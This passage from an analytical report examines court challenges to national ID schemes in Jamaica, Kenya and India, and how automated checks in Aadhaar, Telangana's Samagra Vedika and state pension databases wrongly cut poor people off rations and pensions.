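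By 2025 the Maisha card was the standard card for new applicants. It is unclear whether the courts had finally decided either petition by late 2026. The interim orders did not establish that the scheme was lawful, but every month of issuing cards makes it harder for a court to stop the scheme later.

### Timing, enrolment and the old card

| | Jamaica's 2017 law | Huduma Namba | Maisha Namba |
|---|---|---|---|
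| When judges stopped it | Before it came into force | After mass registration | During the rollout |
| People enrolled by then | None | Nearly 38 million | First users of a gradual rollout |
| Main legal ground | Substance: compulsion, too much data, weak safeguards | Mostly procedure: missing rules, then a missing assessment | Procedure, in the 2023 case |
| Older identity documents | Valid and still issued | Valid and still issued | Valid, but no longer issued to new applicants |
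| Result | Law void | Rollout quashed, scheme later abandoned | Both pauses lifted |

Whether people could still get the old card seems to have mattered more than how many had enrolled in the new scheme. Huduma Namba had far more people in its database than Maisha Namba had cardholders when the court first paused Maisha, yet the Huduma rollout was easier to stop. Most of the 38 million people in the Huduma database had given their data but did not use the new number for anything, while Maisha applicants could not get the old card instead. Three schemes are too few to prove a rule, and different judges decided the cases, but the backlog of applications may explain why the later orders were so short.

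The legal grounds for each ruling affected what the government had to change. Jamaica could not pass the same law again after more consultation, because the judges had rejected compulsory enrolment under threat of prosecution. Kenya's government could keep the scheme's design and meet most of the court's demands by writing regulations and an assessment. A procedural ruling can still stop a scheme for good if the delay outlasts the government behind it, as happened with Huduma Namba, but judges cannot rely on an election to bring this about.

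### Were these schemes rolled back?

In Jamaica, judges stopped the system before it started, so there was nothing to withdraw, and the government later built a milder one. Kenya's Huduma Namba had begun operating, and its cards went out of use. But after a gap of about two years, Maisha Namba took over its main tasks of giving everyone a single number and connecting the state's records, so Huduma Namba was replaced rather than permanently withdrawn. The only part that ended because judges had rejected it outright was the collection of DNA and home coordinates.

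The people who challenged a scheme have not necessarily lost if it returns. Robinson's party wanted a national identity system, and many Kenyans who lack documents would benefit from a fair one. Jamaicans no longer face prosecution for not enrolling, can use other identification at the bank, and have an inspectorate that oversees the authority. The 2017 law offered none of these protections. Kenya's government must also justify its use of personal data under an act that did not exist when it launched Huduma Namba.

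The courts were only partly responsible for the new legal protections. Jamaica's government was already planning a data protection law when Robinson sued, and Kenya's Parliament passed one before the 2020 judgment, although the pending case may have encouraged it to act. The rulings made the clearest difference where they banned specific practices, such as taking DNA or prosecuting people who refused to enrol.

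The improvement in Jamaica also depends on enrolment staying voluntary in practice. Bishop Roy Notice, who leads an umbrella group of churches, said in July that "public confidence will depend on what we experience, not just legislative assurance". Four months later the government made registration a condition of hurricane relief. If the Supreme Court allows this, other agencies could attach the same condition to other benefits, and enrolment could become close to compulsory without a vote in Parliament.

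## India's Aadhaar: a court limits a system already in general use

India's Supreme Court ruled on the Aadhaar identity system in September 2018, eight years after enrolment began. Almost 1.1 billion people had enrolled by then, according to the opinion that three of the five judges signed (Sikri 2018, *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*). Jamaica's judges could void a whole identity law with little disruption because nobody was using the system yet. The Indian court let the government keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare but banned several other uses, some of which Parliament and the government later restored.

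### How Aadhaar identifies and pays people

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents of India, whether or not they are citizens. The government created UIDAI by executive order in 2009. At enrolment an operator records the person's name, date of birth, gender and address, takes a photograph, and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. Software compares the scans with those of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody gets two numbers.

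This search needs a lot of biometric data. A database of 1.1 billion people contains about 600 million billion pairs, so software that wrongly matched one pair in a billion would produce about 600 million false matches. In a 2010 trial with 40,000 people, UIDAI found that fingerprints and irises together were more than ten times as accurate as either alone.

Authentication is easier because it compares one person with one stored record. A ration shop's machine reads the customer's fingerprint and sends it with the Aadhaar number to the central database, which returns yes or no. The database holds nothing about income, so the state's ration list still determines who qualifies. The check can stop a stranger from using someone else's entitlement, but it cannot stop a shopkeeper from handing over four kilos of grain and recording five.

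For wages and cash benefits, the Aadhaar number works as a payment address. The recipient's bank links the number to an account, and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs much of the country's payment network, keeps a directory of these links. The government sends money to the number, and the directory routes it to the most recently linked account. In villages, people often withdraw the cash from a local agent by giving a fingerprint.

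### Where the check fails

Fingerprint software scores how alike two prints are and accepts any score above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. Manual work and age wear prints down, and Sikri also mentions changes from accidents, disease and children's growing fingers. Iris scans can fail for blind people.

Even a readable fingerprint can't be verified if the shop has no signal or the server is down. Errors in the records cause other failures. A clerk may have typed the wrong Aadhaar number into the ration list, or the name there may differ from the one on the card. A wage can go to an old account that the worker has forgotten.

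The rules provide fallbacks. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 requires officials to accept other identification from people who have applied for a number but not yet received one. The government told the Court that people whose authentication failed could still collect benefits by showing their Aadhaar card or enrolment receipt (Manupatra's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy and Ors. vs. Union of India (UOI) and Ors*). In an October 2017 circular, UIDAI told agencies to try an iris scan or a code sent by phone and, if those failed, to accept the card and record the transaction in a register.

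This fallback works only if the dealer knows the rule and is willing to fill in the register. A dishonest dealer can blame the machine for a missed ration and keep the grain.

### Enrolment during six years of litigation

K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012, when no statute authorized it. Another 29 petitions joined his over the next six years, according to *Questions of Fact* (2018), a study by the French foreign policy institute Ifri.

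| Date | People enrolled | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 100 million | Not yet filed |
| End of 2013 | About 500 million | First interim order in force |
| August 2015 | About 900 million | Use restricted to rations and cooking fuel |
| April 2016 | 1 billion | Aadhaar Act just passed, challenge continuing |
| September 2018 | 1.1 to 1.2 billion | Final judgment |

In its first interim order, on 23 September 2013, the Court said that "no person should suffer for not getting the Aadhaar card". In March 2014 it told all authorities to change any form that made the number compulsory. A year later it noted that some officials still insisted on Aadhaar, but declined to look into specific instances.

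In August 2015 the judges allowed the government to use Aadhaar only for food rations, kerosene and cooking gas, and repeated that no benefit could depend on it. That October they added the rural jobs programme, state pensions, a scheme for basic bank accounts and the employees' provident fund. The case was then on hold while a larger bench considered whether India's constitution protects privacy. In August 2017 nine judges held unanimously that it does.

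The orders did little to slow Aadhaar's growth. Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016, and ministries then used it to make the number compulsory for about 139 subsidies, services and benefits. The government argued that the interim orders had applied only while Aadhaar lacked a statute. Justice Dhananjaya Chandrachud, the lone dissenter in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) v. Union of India* (2018), called this a "brazen disregard" of the Court and thought the government should have asked it to change the orders. The majority held that nobody had breached the orders.

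Chandrachud has the better argument, since the orders were to last until the Court decided the case and the Act did not cancel them. But the Court shares the blame, because it knew by March 2015 that officials were ignoring its orders and never required the government to report how many people were losing benefits.

### What the majority struck down and upheld

Four of the five judges upheld most of the Act. The table gives the position of the three-judge opinion that Sikri wrote.

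| Use or rule | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar as a condition for welfare paid from central funds (Section 7) | Upheld | It serves a proper aim, and no milder method would work as well |
| Enrolments made before the Act (Section 59) | Upheld | Cancelling them would force people to enrol again |
| Compulsory link with income tax numbers | Upheld | A statute supports it, and it is proportionate |
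| Passing the Act as a money bill | Upheld | Its main provision concerns public spending |
| Authentication by companies and private individuals (part of Section 57) | Struck down | A contract is not a law, and firms could exploit people's data |
| Compulsory link with bank accounts | Struck down | Disproportionate, because people could lose access to their own money |
| Compulsory link with mobile numbers | Struck down | No law supported it |
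| Keeping authentication records for five years | Struck down | Six months is the most that privacy allows |
| Disclosure for national security on a joint secretary's order | Struck down | A more senior official should decide, preferably with a judge |

The judges also ruled that schools could not demand Aadhaar for admission, and that examination bodies could not require it without a law. Children need a parent's consent to enrol and must be able to leave the system when they turn 18. No child may lose a welfare benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number, because officials must accept other documents.

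### Why the judges kept Aadhaar for welfare

Sikri used a proportionality test much like the one in the Jamaican case. The petitioners did not seriously dispute that the government wanted benefits to reach the right people. They lost at the stage of the test where the court considers whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. Sikri found no such method, mainly because of past fraud in welfare schemes.

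That finding needed more evidence than he gave. Past fraud shows that the old ration system lost grain, but not how much of the loss came from false identities. If dealers took most of the missing grain by giving genuine customers less than their ration, fingerprint checks were the wrong remedy.

On exclusion, Sikri started from UIDAI's claim that its biometrics were 99.76 percent accurate. The petitioners had also used this figure, and they calculated that a failure rate of 0.232 percent would affect 2.76 million people. Sikri answered that shelving Aadhaar would make the other 99.76 percent suffer, and that the remedy was "to plug the loopholes rather than axe a project". He declined to rely on the petitioners' field studies because the government disputed them and nobody had tested them in court.

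The argument assumes that people could not collect benefits without Aadhaar, although India had distributed rations for decades using ration cards. The accuracy figure is also doubtful, because Sikri himself cites a 2012 UIDAI study which found that fingerprints could authenticate 98.13 percent of people. The remaining 1.87 percent is eight times his failure rate, or about 20 million people in a population of 1.1 billion. Iris scans worked for more people, but they help only where a shop has a scanner.

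He also wrote that only the fertiliser subsidy required authentication at every transaction. In fact, ration shops in several states were already checking fingerprints every month, so a customer could fail the check repeatedly.

Justice Ashok Bhushan, the fourth judge in the majority, wrote a separate opinion in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018). He accepted that failed checks had denied some people benefits, but he saw no evidence that more people were going without them than before the Act.

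The Court recorded the Attorney General's promise that no deserving person would lose a benefit because authentication failed, and suggested that UIDAI write alternative identification into its regulations. It did not turn the promise into a supervised order. South Africa's Constitutional Court had learned in 2017 that an assurance it had left unsupervised had not been kept.

### The dissent's plan for the data

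Chandrachud would have struck down the whole system, including everything the government had done since 2009. He held that the Act was not a money bill, which needs only the lower house's approval, and that the government had therefore wrongly bypassed the upper house of Parliament. He also found that the state had not shown why a milder method would fail, and objected to making people's rights depend on "algorithms or probabilities".

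His order would have kept the database for one year but banned anyone from using it. If Parliament passed no suitable law in that time, the government would have had to destroy the data. Phone companies would have had to delete their Aadhaar records at once.

Chandrachud's dissent dealt with a question that the Kenyan courts left open when they stopped Huduma Namba. But its ban on all use of Aadhaar data would have immediately ended fingerprint checks at ration shops and payments to Aadhaar numbers, with no transition period. Shops could probably have gone back to ration cards and paper ledgers. Wages and pensions would have been harder to move where officials no longer had the recipient's account number. A suspension with deadlines for restoring the older methods would have been safer.

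Chandrachud also drew attention to vendor lock-in. A foreign company owned the source code of the software that searches for duplicates, and UIDAI had only a licence to use it. The state could therefore keep its fingerprint records but be unable to inspect or rebuild the program that compares them.

### What came back after 2018

In 2019 Parliament removed Section 57 but changed other laws so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar to verify the identity of customers who agreed. These companies could not refuse service to people without an Aadhaar number. The amendment also met several of the Court's demands by letting children leave the system at 18, letting individuals file complaints, and giving a more senior official the power over security disclosures.

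Rules issued in January 2025 went further by allowing private companies to apply to use Aadhaar authentication for purposes such as "ease of living". The government gave travel, health care and online shopping as examples. A ministry reviews each proposal, and UIDAI must approve it.

Whether this respects the 2018 judgment depends on which of Sikri's reasons for striking down private use carries more weight. One was that private use rested on contracts rather than a law, which Parliament has largely corrected. The other was that companies could exploit biometric data commercially, and a new law does not remove that risk.

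Requirements to use Aadhaar have grown most in wage payments. From 1 January 2024, after extending the deadline several times, the rural development ministry required Aadhaar-based payment for the rural jobs programme. In late December 2023, LibTech India, a research group, counted about 18 million workers, or 12.7 percent of active workers, who were not yet eligible to be paid this way. The ministry said it would consider exemptions case by case for village councils with technical problems. Ineligible workers whose councils got no exemption had to correct their records before being paid. In December 2025, Parliament passed a law to replace the programme.

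The courts have not reversed any of this. In January 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed requests to review its 2018 judgment. Chandrachud (2021) dissented again, on the money bill question. By then another bench had doubted the majority's reasoning on that point, and in October 2023 the Court said it would form a seven-judge bench to settle it (OrissaPOST, *Supreme Court to constitute seven-judge bench to consider issue*, 2023). Supreme Court Observer (2026) counted five seven-judge cases still pending on 30 June 2026, probably including this one. A ruling against the Act could remove Aadhaar's legal basis, but Parliament could then pass the Act again as an ordinary bill.

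The Supreme Court also agreed in late 2019 to consider a challenge to that year's amendment, but it is unclear whether the Court has ruled on it. No court appears to have stopped the 2025 rules or the compulsory wage payments.

### Facial recognition for nutrition rations

In July 2025 the women and child development ministry made facial recognition compulsory for food supplements that pregnant women, new mothers and young children take home from local childcare centres. A worker photographs the recipient, or a small child's parent, and software compares the picture with the Aadhaar photograph. This kind of face matching generally counts as AI even in the narrow sense.

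*Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) reports that 76.9 percent of recipients had completed the verification by August 2025. The other 23.1 percent were at risk of delay, but the figure does not show how many went without food. Childcare workers reported failed scans, server faults, old photographs and families without a mobile phone.

The requirement is hard to reconcile with the 2018 judgment, in which the court told officials to accept other documents for children. A centre that turns away a child because a scan failed is probably breaking that order. The order does not cover pregnant women, who have only a general promise from the Attorney General.

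Withdrawing the face check should be easy, because the centres fed people without it until 2025 and their workers often know the families. Kishwar and Goyal propose making the check optional, suspending it wherever it excludes people, and publishing refusal rates.

Judges have so far dealt with facial recognition in other settings. In August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to police use of it at a protest (The Pioneer, *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*, 2026). In November the Delhi High Court expressed serious concern about profiling customers by linking facial recognition to Aadhaar (Thapliyal, *Profiling Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns*, 2026).

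### How many people lose benefits

Estimates of exclusion differ widely because they measure different things. The finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2016–17, which Chandrachud relied on, gave authentication failure rates of 49 percent in Jharkhand, 37 percent in Rajasthan, 6 percent in Gujarat and 5 percent in one district of Andhra Pradesh. A customer whose authentication fails may succeed with another finger or on another day, so these rates overstate the share who go without grain.

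In 2017 and 2018 IDinsight, the consultancy that later evaluated Kenya's formula, surveyed about 2,950 rural households in Rajasthan, Andhra Pradesh and West Bengal on missed rations and the reasons for them. Problems with Aadhaar kept 2.2 percent of ration recipients in Rajasthan from getting their food in a typical month, and 0.8 percent in each of the other two states. Other faults, such as shops without stock, excluded more people in Rajasthan than Aadhaar did.

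The survey relies on people's memory and their understanding of why the dealer refused them, but it is a better guide to exclusion than a machine's error rate because it counts missed rations. Its results are three to nine times the failure rate that Sikri used. About 800 million Indians receive subsidised grain, so each percentage point represents about 8 million people. A randomised trial in Jharkhand later measured how biometric ration checks affected exclusion and theft.

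### Why the savings figures are disputed

In 2025 the government publicised an estimate that direct transfers and Aadhaar had saved Rs 3.48 trillion, including Rs 1.85 trillion in food subsidies. Officials calculate such figures largely by multiplying the number of names they have removed from benefit lists by the value of each benefit.

This method treats every deletion as a fraud that Aadhaar exposed. Some of the deleted people had died or moved, and ordinary list-cleaning would have found them. Others were eligible, as were many households whose ration cards Telangana cancelled after matching records. Exclusion errors therefore appear in the accounts as savings.

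India's food security law sets the number of people each state may cover, and when a state removes someone from the rolls, it can give that place to another person. Reassigning the place may direct the grain to a needier household, but it does not reduce the subsidy bill.

The error can be large, as the cooking gas subsidy shows. After the government began paying the subsidy into bank accounts, its subsidy bill fell by about Rs 233 billion between April–December 2014 and the same months of 2015. India's Comptroller and Auditor General found that lower gas prices accounted for about Rs 216 billion of the fall. Customers also bought fewer subsidised cylinders, which accounted for about Rs 18 billion, or less than 8 percent, and only part of that could have come from removing duplicates.

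The World Bank made a different mistake in 2016 when it suggested that Aadhaar could save India $11 billion a year. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera traced that number to the total value of the benefits India was paying out. Aadhaar did expose some duplicate and invented recipients, so it may have saved some money, but the published totals are too unreliable to weigh against the harm of exclusion.

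### Did scale decide the case?

In ruling on old enrolments, the judges upheld Section 59 partly because cancelling hundreds of millions of registrations would have made people queue again for the same Aadhaar number. Aadhaar's scale also influenced how Sikri weighed its errors, since he compared the people the system failed with the far larger group who used it.

But scale cannot explain the whole judgment. The judges struck down the requirement to link bank accounts to Aadhaar, even though banks had already linked hundreds of millions of them. Ending the requirement disrupted little, because customers could still use their accounts and prove their identity in other ways. The judges also thought the government's case for the requirement was weak, because the rule treated every account holder as a possible money launderer.

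For welfare, the judges' acceptance of Aadhaar's purpose probably mattered more than the system's size. They believed it brought food and money to poor people, so they trusted UIDAI's accuracy figure and doubted the evidence of exclusion. A smaller system with the same purpose might well have survived too. The interim orders had also given the government three years to build Aadhaar into rations, cooking gas, rural wages and pensions, and the final judgment left all of these uses in place.

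The judges could have taken a middle course by letting ration shops keep using fingerprints while requiring them to accept a ration card from anyone who preferred it. The state would have kept its database and most of its checks on fraud, and customers with worn fingers would not have depended on a dealer's discretion to get their rations.

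## Telangana's record-matching system and its cancelled ration cards

The southern Indian state of Telangana uses record-matching software called Samagra Vedika to check whether a household is poor enough to hold a ration card, which Aadhaar cannot show. From 2016 the state cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards without notice or a hearing, and faulty matches caused some of the errors that followed. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards in the field. Within months they had approved more than 15,000 applications, but the state kept using the software.

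### How the software links two records

Posidex Technologies, a private company, built the system in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted to profile people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). The system links about 30 databases, including those for vehicle registrations, property tax, land, pensions, and electricity and water connections.

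The system matches records by comparing names and addresses, along with birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names where a database has them. It does not rely on a shared identity number. Three weeks after the 2018 Aadhaar judgment, the head of the state's information technology department, Jayesh Ranjan, offered the system to the national government as a way to profile people without Aadhaar (HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020)).

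Engineers call this entity resolution, and Amnesty International describes three stages. The software first cleans the records and sorts them into groups that are likely to contain matches. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which make about 72 million billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. The software then scores the similarity of each remaining pair and treats the two records as a match if the score passes a threshold. Finally, it combines matched records into one profile per person. A single wrong match at the second stage can therefore add a stranger's car, house and tax records to someone's profile.

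The state says the software uses machine learning, which would make it AI even in the narrow sense. Its code is secret, so outsiders cannot check how it scores a pair of records or what threshold it uses.

### A worked example of name matching

Two simple scoring rules show why names are hard to match. The word score is twice the number of words that two names share, divided by the total number of words in both. The letter score counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from one. The first pair of names below comes from a real case, the second is Amnesty International's example of one name spelled two ways, and the third is invented.

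| Names in two databases | Same person? | Word score | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed Ali / Syed Hyder Ali | No | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| N Radha Murali Krishna / N Radha Muralee Krishna | Yes | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| N Radha Murali Krishna / N R M Krishna | Yes | 0.50 | 0.59 |

With the word score, a threshold of 0.7 matches the misspelt Krishna but also merges the two Syeds, who are different people. Raising the threshold to 0.85 keeps the Syeds separate but misses the Krishna match. The letter score does better, but the abbreviated name scores only slightly higher than the two Syeds, so a threshold that gets all three pairs right would soon fail on another name. Addresses and birth dates help if clerks recorded them consistently.

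A false match can deprive a poor family of its rations, while a missed match lets a car owner keep a card. As with fingerprint checks, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Amnesty International argues that a government that bought the software to save money has a reason to accept more false matches. That is plausible, though no outsider has seen how Telangana chose its threshold.

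False matches make up a larger share of all matches when the thing the software looks for is rare. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* compared Telangana's pension rolls with vehicle records and found a four-wheeler or heavy vehicle in the households of about 10,600 of 5 million beneficiaries, or 0.2 percent. Suppose that 0.2 percent of 500,000 ration-card households owned a car, and that the software found every owner but wrongly linked 1 percent of the other households to a car. It would flag 1,000 owners and 4,990 families without a car. Car ownership among card holders may well be higher, but the example shows how little one can conclude about flagged households from Ranjan's claim of 96 percent accuracy.

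### From a match to a lost card

To qualify for a card, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It must not own a four-wheeler or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. If Samagra Vedika finds a close enough match to a record that would disqualify the family under these rules, it tags the family as ineligible.

Officials had to look at this result before deciding on an application. They could follow it or record their reasons and evidence for disagreeing, so following it was less work. Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, that they rejected anyone the algorithm listed as rich, because "people lie and hide their wealth".

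The mass cancellations gave families even less protection. The state called the cards "bogus" and cancelled them without surveying the families' living conditions, according to The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for 'en masse' cancellation*. The Supreme Court learned that the state had used 17 parameters, and the state's lawyer defended the cancellations as part of a national exercise (Deccan Herald). The central government had issued a directive on ration cards in 2016.

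Counts of the cancelled cards range from 1.86 million for 2014 to 2019 to the 2.1 million reported by Deccan Herald. A Telangana card covers about three people on average, so 1.9 million cards would mean nearly 6 million people if every card belonged to a real family, but some were probably duplicates. It is unclear how many cancellations came from Samagra Vedika, because the lower count starts two years before the software existed and the families' lawyer also blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers.

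### The Supreme Court's order and the recheck

S.Q. Masood, an activist at the Hyderabad non-profit ASEEM, which works with marginalised communities, challenged the cancellations in 2020. The Telangana High Court dismissed the case in March 2021, reasoning that the pandemic lockdown had ended. The Supreme Court called this order "cryptic" and issued its own on 27 April 2022.

In the Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), two judges told the state to verify in the field all the cards it had cancelled under the 2016 directive and to consider card holders' complaints without undue delay. The state's most senior official had to file a sworn statement on any checks made before the cancellations and on progress since. The judges planned to hear the case again after three weeks.

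This was close to a supervised order, but it did not restore any cards during the checks, so each month's delay left families without their cards for longer. The judges also placed no limit on the software.

The latest figures that the Pulitzer Center could find run to July 2022:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cards cancelled | About 1,900,000 |
| Applications for verification | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
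| Applications approved | 15,471 |
| Applications still waiting | 286,165 |

The Court had ordered checks on every cancelled card, but these figures cover only families who applied. Families with about 1.4 million cancelled cards did not apply. Some may have known that they no longer qualified, while others may never have heard about the recheck.

Officials approved 7.5 percent of the applications they processed. At that rate, they would approve about 37,000 applications in total. Applying the rate to every cancelled card gives about 143,000 eligible families, which is probably too many, because eligible families had more reason to apply than ineligible ones. But the rate may be too low, because families had to prove their case to officials who often trusted the software. A family's circumstances could also have changed between the cancellation and the recheck.

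The state has said that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. Five percent of the cancelled cards would be 95,000 families, six times the number it had approved by July 2022. Results also seem to have differed between districts. Parasa, in a fact-check for the company Logically, cites local reports that Medchal district deleted 95,040 cards and restored around 983, or about 1 percent, after a recheck.

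### One widow's attempt to get her card back

Bismillah Bee, a widow of 67, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her ration card let her and her husband buy up to 12 kilos of rice at 1 rupee a kilo, when the market price was about 40. The state cancelled it in 2016. Officials held her application for a new card for more than four years, then rejected it in 2021, saying the family owned a car.

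The software had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. It is unclear whether the same match caused the 2016 cancellation. ASEEM helped her find the car's registration number and trace the real owner. When she showed officials the evidence, they admitted the mistake. But they refused her again, this time saying her family's income was too high, although the Pulitzer Center reports that it was not.

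Bismillah Bee and at least four other women petitioned the Telangana High Court. In November 2023 the court found two of the petitioners eligible. One was Maher Bee. The state had rejected her family for owning a car, but they had none, and her husband could not drive because polio had paralysed his leg. She still could not get a card until the state next issued new ones. In January 2024 Bismillah Bee was still waiting, more than seven years after losing her rations.

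The vehicle match was easy to correct because a registration has one owner and anyone with the number can look it up. The second reason was harder for Bee to disprove, since few people who peel garlic for a living have records of their income. The Supreme Court's order also did not compensate families for the grain they had missed.

### The software after the ruling

A different party took over the state government in December 2023 and invited people to apply for new ration cards. The government received about 2 million applications and screened them with the same software (South First, *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024).

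Ranjan defended the decision. He told South First that the algorithm now filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications, compared with 84 percent before. He also said that Al Jazeera, which first published the Pulitzer Center's investigation, had found only one genuine applicant whom the algorithm had excluded. But the state had already approved 15,471 applications in its own recheck. The 95 percent figure also measures only the share of spurious applications that the software catches, so software that rejected every application would score 100 percent.

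Ranjan said that officials made individual checks when the system missed a genuine beneficiary, but these checks did not change the matching rule. If the state had required a home visit before every refusal, it could have kept using the software to flag cases for investigation and prevented most false matches from leaving families without rations.

By 2025 the state was visiting applicants' homes as it made its first large issue of new cards in a decade. Deccan Chronicle reported that officials were using detailed field surveys to work through the applications, and *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that teams looked for vehicles and electricity bills. Murthy (2025), in *Telangana*, reports that by mid-July the state had received more than 2.8 million applications that year, approved 369,095 and rejected 16,391. About 2.4 million were still undecided,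 so the visits were slow, but officials approved nearly 96 percent of the applications they decided.

In July 2026 Telangana had 10.5 million ration cards covering 34 million people, up from about 9 million cards before the recent expansion (Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*). Many families who lost their cards after 2016 may be among the new holders, but the totals are not enough to confirm this. It is unclear whether Samagra Vedika still screens applications, or whether the Supreme Court has closed Masood's case, which it was still hearing in January 2024. Card holders had to complete an electronic identity check by 31 July 2026 to avoid an interruption in their rations.

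### Were the old inspections worse?

Ranjan's main defence is that inspections under the old system depended on officials' discretion and were "opaque and misused and led to corruption". The best evidence for this comes from the national auditor's review of Telangana's pensions, which local officials still approved largely by hand between 2018 and 2021. The review did not cover ration cards, but the two schemes had similar rules on income and cars.

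Ranjan was right that manual checks left room for favouritism and theft. Auditors examined 960 pension cases and found that officials had approved a third of them without a verification report and a fifth without an application. Elsewhere they found 38 cases of officials using their own fingerprints to draw the pensions of people who had died. In September 2020 the state added 36,690 pensioners in three districts while almost 99,000 other eligible people waited, and the auditors found no justification for the choice.

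The Comptroller and Auditor General of India also recommended linking the pension rolls to other databases, but the same review shows why flagged cases need to be checked. Auditors interviewed 480 pensioners and judged 32 of them ineligible based on what the pensioners said. When the government checked these 32 cases, it confirmed 15, found 11 people eligible and had not finished with 6. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even face-to-face interviews can produce many false alarms.

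Linking the data did not ensure that officials acted on it. The pensions agency gave its lists to Samagra Vedika in 2019, but in March 2021 it was still paying 180,297 people whom the department itself had marked for exclusion.

The claim that the software made decisions more transparent is much weaker. The state refused to release the source code because Posidex had "rights over" it. An official eventually offered a reporter from The Reporters' Collective a demonstration, but it was a fast slide show that she could not record or copy. Amnesty International spent a year trying to test EntityMatch, the general product behind Samagra Vedika, with invented records, but buying access cost too much. Masood said that local officials used to be able to give people answers but now did not know why the system had rejected someone.

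Like Aadhaar's fingerprint checks, the software could not stop dealers from stealing grain. Maher Bee told reporters that she bought ration rice from dealers who had siphoned it off and charged her 10 rupees a kilo instead of 3.

Visiting families before cancelling their cards would have been a large but possible job. At ten visits a day per inspector, 1.9 million households would take 190,000 working days, or 200 days for about 950 inspectors. Inspectors can take bribes, but they can see whether a car is parked outside. A family can also appeal against a written report more easily than against a secret score.

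### Living pensioners recorded as dead

In the northern state of Haryana, a similar system stopped people's pensions because it listed them as dead. Haryana made its family identity database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, compulsory for welfare in 2020. The database links people's records by Aadhaar number, so it should confuse people with similar names less often than Samagra Vedika does. But village operators typed in much of the data, and the state has not explained whether the operators or the software caused the errors.

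Dhuli Chand, aged 102, lost his pension in 2022 and could not persuade officials that he was alive, even in person. That September he rode to meet them in a mock wedding procession with a band, and the state restored his pension (the Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024)). Ram Chander and his wife Ompati needed about six months, a sworn statement that they were alive and repeated trips to government offices. Their status in the family database changed to "Alive" in July 2022, but another database still listed them as dead, so the payments did not resume until officials corrected that one too.

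After Chand's protest, Haryana's government held correction camps across the state. In August 2023 the chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 people whose old-age pensions had stopped because of the database were eligible. That is 70 percent, compared with 7.5 percent in Telangana's recheck. The two rates have different bases, because Haryana's covers everyone whose pension had stopped in this way and Telangana's covers only applications that officials had processed. The gap may also be partly due to the fact that it is easier for people to prove they are alive than to prove they are poor.

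The chief minister said the state had corrected most of the records and restored the benefits. The state kept using the database, and in 2025 The Tribune reported on another living pensioner whom the database had listed as dead. An official blamed Aadhaar details that nobody had updated in the family database.

Rajasthan, which has more than 9 million pensioners, cancelled about 1.3 million pensions in 2023–24 on the ground that the recipients had died or moved away. Many had, but the list also included people too frail to leave home. Officials said that automated processes had made 95 percent of the decisions to record a pensioner as dead. Sangri Devi, who is 81 and visually impaired, went without her pension for two and a half years before an activist checked on his phone and found that the reason given was "Death". A reporter met nine pensioners who had had trouble with the digital checks,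 and two of them died while still cut off, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Companies Gain, Elders Lose* (2025).

At the end of 2024 a senior official promised in writing that the pensions department would give clearer reasons. When records disagreed, it would stop payment but not cancel the pension until someone had checked in person. It might also pay up to 36 months of arrears instead of 12. Local officers could now reopen cancelled pensions, and village assemblies could confirm who had died. These changes do more to fix the process than anything Telangana offered, but a stopped pension still leaves an old person without money during the check. In August 2025 some pensioners who had been restored to the rolls were still waiting for their arrears.

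Rajasthan was meanwhile choosing a company to build a machine-learning system that would, among other things, remove ineligible people from welfare lists. The state was already using its records to take people off the rolls. A senior official in its information technology department said it could also use them to start pensions automatically when people reached the qualifying age, but did not do so yet because the records were not reliable enough.

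## Measured cases from two Indian states: Jharkhand and Andhra Pradesh

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, reversed two changes to its food rations within a year. In late 2017 it suspended a rule that cut ration shops' grain supplies according to electronic sales records. In August 2018 it ended a pilot that gave people cash to buy their rations, one day after the central government agreed. Researchers surveyed households during both episodes. Some of them also studied a biometric payment scheme in Andhra Pradesh, further south, which officials nearly scrapped even though most users preferred it. These systems checked fingerprints, transferred money and counted grain, but did not make predictions about people.

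### Cash to buy rice in Nagri

Nagri is a block, or subdistrict, on the outskirts of Jharkhand's capital, Ranchi. About 12,100 households there had ration cards, and 56 shops served them. Until October 2017 people gave a fingerprint at the shop and bought rice at Rs 1 a kilo. Under the pilot, the state paid Rs 31.60 a kilo into an Aadhaar-linked bank account, and the same shop sold the same rice for Rs 32.60. A family of five with an ordinary card received Rs 790 a month for 25 kilos.

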